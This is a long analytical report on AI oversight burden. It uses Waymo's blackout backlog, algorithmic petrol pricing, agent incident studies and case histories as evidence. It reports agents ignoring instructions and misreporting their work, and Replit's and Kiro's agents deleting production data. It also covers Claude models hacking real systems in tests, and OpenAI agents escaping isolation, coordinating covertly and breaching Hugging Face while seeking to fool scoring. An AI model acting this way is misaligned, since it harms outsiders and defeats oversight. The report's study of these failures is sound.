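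The amount of help per mile is also unknown. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo reports only that requests per mile have fallen. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and cause about 6% now. These are shares of all sessions, so they do not show whether the total has fallen.

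Assistants can also add errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the violation.

The staffing figures may already be out of date, because Waymo served six cities in February 2026 and 13 metropolitan areas by September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*).

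Moving from level 2 to level 4 changes the interaction structure as well as the autonomy level. Each level 2 car has its own supervisor, while driverless cars share a pool of assistants. A driverless car may therefore have to wait because other cars need help, and this dependence mattered a great deal in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

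According to Waymo's later filing, the first lights failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so not all the stops were at dark lights.

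Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. At a hearing in early January, its representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

City officials described a more serious disruption. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also says at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

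Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car to clear the streets, but the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that first responders had to move many. Either way, first responders did some of the work of supervising the fleet, and Waymo's staffing ratio does not include them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A single car that stops and asks for help at a dark junction is being cautious, but the trouble arose because hundreds of cars did so at the same time.

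### How simultaneous requests break a staffing ratio

Waymo plans its staffing from records of help requests, broken down by city, time of day and miles driven. This works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because when one car is having difficulty, the others usually are not. It works less well when a power cut gives many cars the same problem at once.

Suppose 10 assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds (all numbers here are invented). On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours. By the fan-out formula, one assistant can then serve 241 cars (120/0.5 + 1), so the fleet needs only three or four of its 10 assistants. During a power cut, each car asks for help after every 5 minutes of driving. One assistant can then serve only 11 cars (5/0.5 + 1), so the fleet needs 73 assistants.

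With only ten people answering requests, the fleet nearly stops. They can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 40 minutes. A car drives for 5 minutes and then waits for about 35. The annual average would not reveal this, because a five-hour power cut once a year would raise the average number of requests per car by only about 1%.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that the cars share the streets, so a waiting car can block the cars behind it, including other robotaxis. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the assistants treat each car as a separate problem. They would need to understand how the cars are blocking one another, which takes longer than answering a question about one junction.

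The cars were at level 4 before, during and after the power cut, so a change in autonomy level cannot explain the backlog. But driving did get harder, so even a single robotaxi would have asked for more help than usual. Two observations suggest that the number of simultaneous requests also mattered. Waymo reports that the same confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, and the cars coped with dark traffic lights for several hours that day before the backlog formed. Neither is conclusive, because Waymo gives no figures for the smaller outages and traffic conditions changed during the afternoon. A better test would compare waiting times when junctions go dark over many days with waiting times when the same number go dark in one evening.

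Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as being without power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. If the cars in the example asked once an hour instead of every 5 minutes, ten assistants could serve all 800. Giving the cars more freedom would then reduce the burden of oversight. Whether this is safe depends on how often the assistants were preventing mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

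Another option is to run fewer cars. Zoox said in its letter to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. In the example, ten assistants could keep 110 cars moving through the power cut. The company would lose most of its trips for the evening, but fewer cars would be stuck at junctions.

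### Petrol stations that price by algorithm

Competing petrol stations can see and respond to each other's prices, whereas Waymo's cars were linked through a shared pool of assistants. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when German stations began to use pricing software that learns from experience, which became widely available in 2017. The software sets a price using data such as the station's sales, its rivals' prices and the weather, then adjusts its approach according to the result.

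Germany is a good place to study automated pricing because petrol stations there have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also gives pricing software nearly complete data on rival stations' prices.

The software's autonomy probably varied little between stations. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that its developers say a large majority of users let it run without human intervention. Owners could still set limits, such as a minimum price.

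No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week in which each of four habits changed most sharply:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's change
- how strongly its price followed the cost of crude oil
- how strongly its price followed the local weather

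A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise new technology for all its stations, however good their managers are.

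The effect of automated pricing on margins depended on local competition. A station with no rival in its postcode area did not significantly raise its margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, after adopting it. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted automated pricing. If both did, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, in the January 2021 version of the study. Prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

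The pattern stayed the same as the researchers revised their methods, although the size of the effect changed. The table includes working papers from July and August 2020.

| Version | Average rise in adopters' margins | Rise where all local rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 12% | About 30% |
| August 2020 | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 | 9% | 38% |
| Final version, as summarised in 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% |

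The last row covers areas with two or three stations, and the others cover areas with two. In every version, margins did not rise in these areas unless all the stations adopted.

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Over a similar period, stations in these areas became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Immediate matching would make price cuts pointless. A station that cuts its price by 2 cents gains customers until its rival responds. The cut may pay for itself if that takes a day, but if it takes a few minutes, the station just earns less on every litre. Assad and colleagues conclude that the software learned not to undercut, without any agreement between the owners.

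### How far the petrol study supports the structure claim

Margins in the area stay the same when one station lets software set its prices, but rise by more than a third once its rival does too. The effect of greater autonomy at one station therefore depends on what the other station uses, as the interaction claim predicts. However, the study measured profit margins, not the work of supervision, so it supports that claim only with regard to harm.

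The most basic doubt about the result is that a change in pricing habits doesn't prove a station adopted new software. A station might look like an adopter only because its manager responds by hand to a rival's frequent price changes. The researchers thought this unlikely in their July 2020 paper, because they found many areas in which only one of the two stations seemed to have adopted.

The method for predicting adoption could also fail if a brand's head office introduced the software and a new pricing strategy at the same time, because the strategy, not the software, might have raised margins. As a check, the researchers predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband instead, since the software needs a fast connection. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

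Nobody knows whether rival stations were using the same software. If they were, the supplier's program may have been coordinating prices centrally, using data from both. If not, each program may have learned separately from the other's prices. These structures call for different oversight, because a regulator could inspect one supplier in the first case but would have to study how different programs behave together in the second. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities start with a census of which stations use which software.

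They also suggest testing pricing software in simulated markets before stations use it. Testing each program alone would not be enough, because the petrol results show that a program that is harmless against a human manager may raise prices against another program. Five programs would make 15 possible pairings, including each program with a copy of itself, and 35 possible combinations in an area with three stations. The tests would also have to run long enough for the programs to learn, since an inspector in Germany who checked after six months would probably have found nothing wrong.

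## Incident records, usage data and user reports

Evidence from cars and petrol stations may not apply to agents that write code, answer customers or manage files. For these agents, the main evidence from everyday use comes from public incident databases, companies' usage logs and user reports. The databases show what went wrong, while the logs and reports show how people supervise agents. None of these sources directly measures how much supervision the work needs.

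### 695 incidents at two autonomy levels

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed people who were using or encountering it. The incidents come from two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise publicly reported cases. The study defines "agent" broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants, because the researchers wanted to compare failures at low autonomy with those of agents that act by themselves.

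The researchers coded autonomy by the role the user actually had when the failure happened. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each contribution the system made, and high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. They counted 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy.

Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.95 for autonomy and 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure. They therefore interpreted the news reports similarly, but the reports may be wrong or incomplete.

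The study uses only two autonomy levels, which is too few for a good test of whether oversight burden follows autonomy level. It classes an agent as highly autonomous both when the user approves a plan before the agent starts and when the user only sees a summary afterwards, so it cannot compare approval with notification.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 modes, and a single incident could involve several. All 12 occurred at both levels. The percentages in the table are shares of the incidents at each level.

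| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear provenance | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Boundary violation | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Unclear agent role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |
| Insufficient control | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
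| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Limited visibility | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| No timely intervention | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

Unclear provenance means that users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it. It is much more common among the low-autonomy incidents. Limited visibility means that users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do. It has 19 cases in both the low- and high-autonomy groups, but makes up twice as large a share of the high-autonomy incidents because there are fewer of them. With so few cases, a few more news stories could change this difference.

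The two levels differ most in the last row, which covers failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop. Boundary violations, in which the agent does more than the user asked, make up the same share at both levels, though one might have expected them to be typical of highly autonomous agents.

### How failures change with autonomy

The researchers then compared the low- and high-autonomy incidents for each mode. They concluded that autonomy changes what form a failure takes, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

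At low autonomy, unclear provenance usually meant that one piece of content was credited to the wrong source, such as newspaper articles that ChatGPT had invented. A reader could check by searching for the article. At high autonomy, people received the finished product of steps that nobody had watched. Limited visibility changed similarly. At low autonomy, a single action or setting was hidden. At high autonomy, a whole course of background work was hidden, including instructions that the agent had not yet carried out.

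At low autonomy, harm more often depended on a person acting on the system's output. At high autonomy, the agent could change files, accounts or other people's arrangements before anyone reviewed the step. Some of the people harmed had never used the agent, and some actions destroyed the backups needed to reverse them. A finance officer who finds a wrong figure in a draft can correct it, but if an agent has already paid an invoice using that figure, she has to recover the money.

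This part of the study is less secure than the counts. The researchers measured their agreement on modes and autonomy, but they did not code reach or reversibility for each incident. Some low-autonomy failures also harmed outsiders and were hard to correct, as when Microsoft's Copilot repeatedly described a journalist as a criminal. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

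Access is another possible explanation. Many of the high-autonomy agents could delete files or spend money, while many of the low-autonomy systems could only produce text or images. Wang and colleagues describe reversibility as depending on what an agent has permission to do, so their findings fit the access claim at least as well as the level claim. Testing the two claims separately would require comparing incidents in which agents had the same permissions but different autonomy levels, and news reports rarely give enough detail to identify them.

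The researchers also argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails, not whether it fails. This does not follow from finding every failure mode at both autonomy levels, since a mode can occur at both and still be far rarer at one. The finding also depends partly on how they built the categories, which they developed from a collection where about two thirds of the incidents were at low autonomy. They acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories.

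The claim that approval steps can fail is better supported, because a few clear cases are enough to show it. In some incidents, no approval step covered the action that did the damage. In another, an agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a rule that required two people to sign off.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often failures happen. The databases do not record how much people use systems at each autonomy level. Low- and high-autonomy systems would have the same rate of reported incidents only if people used the low-autonomy systems about 1.9 times as much (453/242). The high-autonomy systems would have about five times the rate if people used the low-autonomy systems ten times as much, and about half the rate if people used both equally.

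The study also misses many relevant incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the databases. The databases themselves are incomplete. In a comparison of 20 records from one and 16 from the other, only six incidents appeared in both.

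The databases rely heavily on journalists, who are more likely to cover severe harm, consumer products and events in English-speaking countries. Companies do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made to US securities regulators, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents. The date in the database fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where both dates were known. Wang and colleagues copied the databases in June 2026, so they probably missed many failures from that spring.

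Srivastava and Sah, whose model of automation risk predicts that harm rises with automation, set out what a proper test would need:

- more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 at low automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference
- experts who code the automation level with a kappa above 0.75
- an estimate of the loss in each incident
- the number of deployments from which the incidents came

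The 695 incidents easily meet the requirements for sample size and agreement between coders, but they cannot be used for the test because the data do not include the losses or the number of deployments.

Srivastava and Sah also call for records of near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they took effect. The lack of these records matters most for measuring oversight, because incident databases leave out most of the cases in which oversight worked. Suppose one company's agents make 100 serious errors and its reviewers catch 99, while another company's agents make one error and nobody catches it. Each company would have one incident on record, although the first did far more review work.

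Even with all this information, a hidden difference between the systems could explain the result. Srivastava and Sah suggest using a formula to calculate how strong that difference would have to be. If highly automated systems caused harm three times as often, the formula gives 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. A hidden factor could then explain the whole gap only if its links to automation and to harm each had a risk ratio of at least 5.4. Access might have links that strong, since an agent that can move money is probably much more likely both to run with high autonomy and to cause a loss.

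One of their proposals would largely avoid this problem by using rules that require human review above a certain value. Suppose a bank must have a person approve every payment above $10,000. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 go through the same agents and accounts, but only the larger ones need human approval. Comparing errors just below and just above the limit would nearly isolate the effect of approval. The comparison would not work if staff or agents split payments to stay under the limit. The bank would also have to record review time to learn anything about burden.

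The databases are even less useful for testing the structure claim. According to Wang and colleagues, neither records the autonomy level, how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. Researchers would also need to know how many agents took part and how they were connected. Their study excludes failures that stay entirely among agents, which classifications such as MAST cover. If a support agent quotes a wrong price because another agent corrupted the customer's record, the news report may mention only the support agent.

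### A finer autonomy code that nobody has reported on

The study of 1,901 incidents comes closer to providing the data needed to test whether oversight burden follows autonomy level, because its coding instructions distinguish four degrees of human involvement. In the first, the system's act takes effect without anyone reviewing it or being able to stop it. In the second, a person monitors the system and can intervene. In the third, a person approves or carries out each decision, and in the fourth, a person acts and uses the system only as a tool. Unlike Wang and colleagues' two levels, this code separates approving an action from monitoring it.

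However, Allmendinger and colleagues report no results by this code, because they were studying whether companies had told investors about the risks. They do report that companies never disclosed the type of risk behind 58% of the incidents the study labels "human interaction". That label covers harm that arises when people use or encounter a system, for example through deception or over-reliance, and is separate from the autonomy code.

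The researchers have released their data, so someone else could count the incidents by degree of human involvement, although that count would still lack usage figures. The data cover all 9,001 incidents they collected, not only the 1,901 they could compare with company filings, so they include incidents involving private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How people supervise a coding agent

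Usage logs record ordinary work as well as failures. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run watch it and step in when necessary.

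Experienced users give fewer approvals but interrupt more often, so whether they supervise more or less depends on which count is used. Neither count shows how long they spent watching or how many serious errors they missed. The figures describe the oversight people give, which may be more or less than the work needs.

Suppose a company will accept two uncaught serious errors per thousand sessions, and its agent makes ten. Users then need to catch at least eight of them. A group that catches eight and a group that catches only five might approve and interrupt equally often, so the company could not distinguish them from the logs alone. It would need independent reviewers to recheck a random sample of sessions and count the errors that users missed.

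The same problem makes it hard to interpret the rise in automatic approval. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to leave alone, or they may have stopped paying attention because nothing had gone wrong recently. They may also give the agent different tasks than beginners do. To find out whether approving each step prevents serious errors, researchers would have to randomly assign the approval setting across similar tasks.

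### Failures that users notice and fail to notice

Users see many failures that never reach the press. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded complaints that an agent was simply not capable enough. An AI classifier found such failures in 4,367 posts, which contained 6,623 separate examples.

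The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15% of examples). The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected course or an agreed plan (12%), or reported actions it had not taken (10%). Users also described 276 cases in which an agent took a serious step without asking, and 81 in which it asked for permission or input unnecessarily.

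These numbers are not failure rates either, because people are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual events and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. The researchers therefore used the posts to identify the kinds of failure, and surveyed 73 experienced users to estimate how common each kind is. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds, so only 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

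The survey shows that spontaneous reports can be unreliable. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure that fitted the definition when asked to recall one without prompting. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents giving excessive praise or apologies had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it beforehand. Across the 23 kinds of failure, neither the number of Reddit reports nor unprompted recall was clearly related to how many participants had experienced each kind.

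Participants also tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. The correlation between average severity and average ease of noticing was −0.61. They rated bypassing security controls and taking serious steps without asking as both severe and hard to notice. If they are right, people overseeing agents will tend to focus on visible annoyances and give too little attention to serious failures that are harder to see.

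Mittal and colleagues measured opinions about scenarios, not whether people caught the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. This may be partly because people who miss a failure do not know they have experienced it.

How serious people consider a failure is also a poor guide to how much work it causes. One participant inspected all of an agent's changes, discarded them and made the correction by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. In one of the Reddit posts, a user complained that supervising an agent through a task took several times longer than doing it alone.

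For the long term, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of the measures they proposed). Others would check more of the work themselves or restrict the agent's permissions. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose new instructions or more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose restricting permissions.

This difference could affect how much they have to check later. An agent can ignore an instruction, as several of Wang and colleagues' incidents show, so a careful user still has to check whether it obeyed. She does not have to check for deletions if the agent has no permission to delete files. Experienced users may therefore be choosing the remedy that is quickest to apply but leaves them more to review.

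### What effective oversight takes

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data and Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph, in a way that scientists would accept. Its staff run repeatable tasks and then examine the results, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

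Some tasks looked complete until the scientists reviewed them more closely and found, for example, that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who judged only the final result could have accepted it. In science, other researchers need to know that the method behind a result was sound, so the reviewer has to examine how the agent worked, which takes longer than reading the answer.

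Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time to deal with a failure. They argue that companies concentrate on intervention and neglect the other three. They call oversight nominal when a user has a pause button or an approval prompt but lacks the information or authority to use it well.

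For the quarterly report, the finance officer would need to know that agents sometimes take figures from the wrong quarter. She would also need to see which ledger an agent opened, have the authority to hold back the report, and discover the mistake before publication. An approval prompt gives her a chance to intervene, but if it shows only the finished report, she may have no reason to refuse.

The four components also suggest how each competing claim could be partly right. A higher autonomy level mainly leaves less time to intervene before an action. A more complicated structure makes the agents' work harder to observe. Access determines how much damage remains after a late intervention. If so, a company could remove approvals with little added risk only when an agent's actions are easy to trace and reverse.

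Passi and Singh describe three ways to supervise an agent: steering it before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. Each has limits. Constant monitoring would remove much of the benefit of delegating, while an audit may come too late. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. Teams of agents are harder still, they argue, because one agent may pass incomplete information to another. The laboratory's comparison of different agent systems does not test this claim about teams, which would require comparing different ways of connecting the same agents.

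The laboratory is also unusual because its staff are looking for failures and have the expertise to recognise them. Their practices are a better guide to the oversight the work needs than to the oversight it would get in a busy office.

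## Cases tested against both explanations

Unlike incident counts, a well-documented case can sometimes separate the effects of autonomy, interaction structure and access, because one can ask whether the harm would still have happened if one of the three had been different. The relevant facts in each case are how autonomous the agent was at the time of the failure, which agents and shared resources it interacted with, what it could access, whether anyone could undo what it did, and what would have warned an overseer beforehand.

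### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a company founder who was using the agent. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it did so "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

The founder had ordered the agent to change nothing during the freeze, so it formally had no autonomy over the database. But the software allowed it to delete the database without anyone's approval, and the founder found out afterwards, which is level 7 or 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The case supports the claim that oversight burden follows autonomy level only if that level is defined by what the software allowed rather than what the founder had ordered.

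Structure explains little here, since there was one person, one agent and one database. Access explains more, because the agent kept its permission to delete throughout the freeze. An overseer who checked that permission would have known that the freeze depended entirely on the agent obeying it. Undoing such a deletion requires a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug when it took down AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The outage lasted about 13 hours and affected one region in mainland China. Gizmodo relays a Financial Times report in which anonymous employees said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says that no customer contacted it about the outage.

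The two accounts are largely consistent on permissions. Changes of this kind normally need approval from two people, and Kiro requests authorisation by default. But the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and the agent inherited them. Amazon told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

That contrast is hard to maintain, because the same misconfigured role both widened Kiro's access and removed the approvals. Amazon's remedies also include mandatory peer review for production access, which is an approval step. Amazon is right that any tool or person with that role could have caused an outage. But this outage also required a decision to delete a live environment to fix a bug, and by the employees' account the agent made that decision.

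The risk was visible beforehand in the role's permissions. A senior employee quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

A later incident at Amazon's retail business involved much less autonomy, since the agent only gave advice and a person carried out the action. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The error passed from a shared document to the agent and then to the engineer, so the structure of the interactions mattered even with a single agent. Access mattered too, since Amazon says its systems let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

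### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. A fuller assessment by Anthropic in September 2026 added a fourth incident. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

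One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the hosting site removed it. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The fourth broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

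The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input, so their autonomy was high. Each run had one model working alone, so the structure was as simple as possible. A lone agent can therefore do serious harm to outsiders. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The connection would have been easy to discover by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine.

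Harmful behavior depends on the model as well as its access. When Anthropic simulated part of the scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same task. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

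### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI reports that they obtained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

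METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how roughly 1,200 agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had designed an independent structure, but the agents actually worked as a mesh built on shared memory. A graph based on the design would have omitted the links between them.

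Agents that share a board can combine rare discoveries. In an invented example, an attack needs two separate discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes both is about 0.07%. If they share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance that the group makes both is (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰)², or about 25%. In the actual case, one agent found working credentials and posted them for the others. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after an agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files.

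METR thinks the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result. But METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents looked for a general way to fool the test's scoring system but never found one.

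Autonomy mattered as well. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning. The 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700)). Agents given unsolved tasks had a reason to look for another way, and those allowed more reasoning had time to find the board. Without a shared store, the extra time might have done less harm, as the interaction claim predicts.

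Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access, but nobody could take back the private data they had copied.

The incident also shows how much work it takes to trace a failure through many connected agents. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each were only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The team had to rely on AI agents, which made errors and were hard to check.

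The failures in Anthropic's tests were hard to find because there were so many transcripts to search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, and it later scanned about 481 million. But once Anthropic had found an incident, investigators did not have to work out how hundreds of agents had influenced one another.

### Singh's case against blaming autonomy

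OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a test in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the store, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, and agents created a new one on 8 July.

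Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing this as agents "going rogue" treats autonomy as the cause and hides the conditions OpenAI created. The agents had what he and Passi call "delegated discretion", the freedom to choose how to pursue a task, but the company remained responsible for enforcing the limits on that freedom. He compares the decision to restart with the Challenger disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how, before that disaster, repeated judgements that a risk was manageable had made further problems acceptable. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to have the power to block a restart even after engineers have repaired the faulty service.

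The timeline supports Singh's claim about responsibility, since people decided to resume the tests. It also extends the claim about interaction structure to OpenAI's own staff. Some responders knew about the message board in June, but that knowledge did not reach the people leading the response in July, a communication failure that giving the agents less autonomy would not have fixed.

But autonomy is still relevant under Singh's argument, because the conditions OpenAI created included the agents' freedom and long running times. One can hold the company responsible and still conclude that it gave the agents too much autonomy.

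### Would fewer delegated decisions have prevented the harm?

Someone who thinks the burden follows autonomy level could reply that agents which had to ask before every consequential action would have done none of this, however their interactions were structured. This is convincing for Replit, because a founder who had just ordered a freeze would have refused to let the agent delete the database. It is also fairly convincing for Kiro, where the normal rule required two approvals.

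It is less convincing for the Claude tests. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the internet connection. A reviewer who believed the company on the screen was fictional might well have approved the attack, since attacking it was the assignment.

AI monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated. A useful check needed independent information, as in Zheng, Li and colleagues' experiment with a shared, out-of-date source. Here, a record of which real systems the model was contacting could have provided it.

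The number of OpenAI agents is the obstacle to having people approve their actions. If 1,200 agents each asked for approval every ten minutes, people would have to answer 120 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per request, that would require 60 reviewers at all times, and 20,000 agents would require 1,000 reviewers. The company would have to run far fewer agents or automate most of the approvals. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the AI reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

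OpenAI's staff had also kept for themselves the important decision of whether to continue the tests. They let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July. Leaving a decision to people helps only if they have the relevant facts.

Agents could also have reported the problem themselves, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought they had no way to do so. A reporting channel would have removed that obstacle, but it might have made little difference because so few agents considered reporting.

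### Do access and reversibility explain more?

The access claim fits all four main cases, because each time the agents could reach more than the people responsible expected.

| Case | Expected access | Actual access | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes during the freeze | Power to delete the live database | The deletion, without a separate backup |
| Kiro | Changes only with two approvals | An engineer's unusually broad permissions | 13 hours of lost service |
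| Claude tests | Fictional systems only | The open internet | Copying of data and running of malicious code |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolated environments and a package store | Another company's production systems | Copying of private data |

Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne similarly says in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that access to data, tools, identities and outside systems can greatly increase the "blast radius" of a mistake. In the first three cases, checking permissions or network connections would have given a practical warning.

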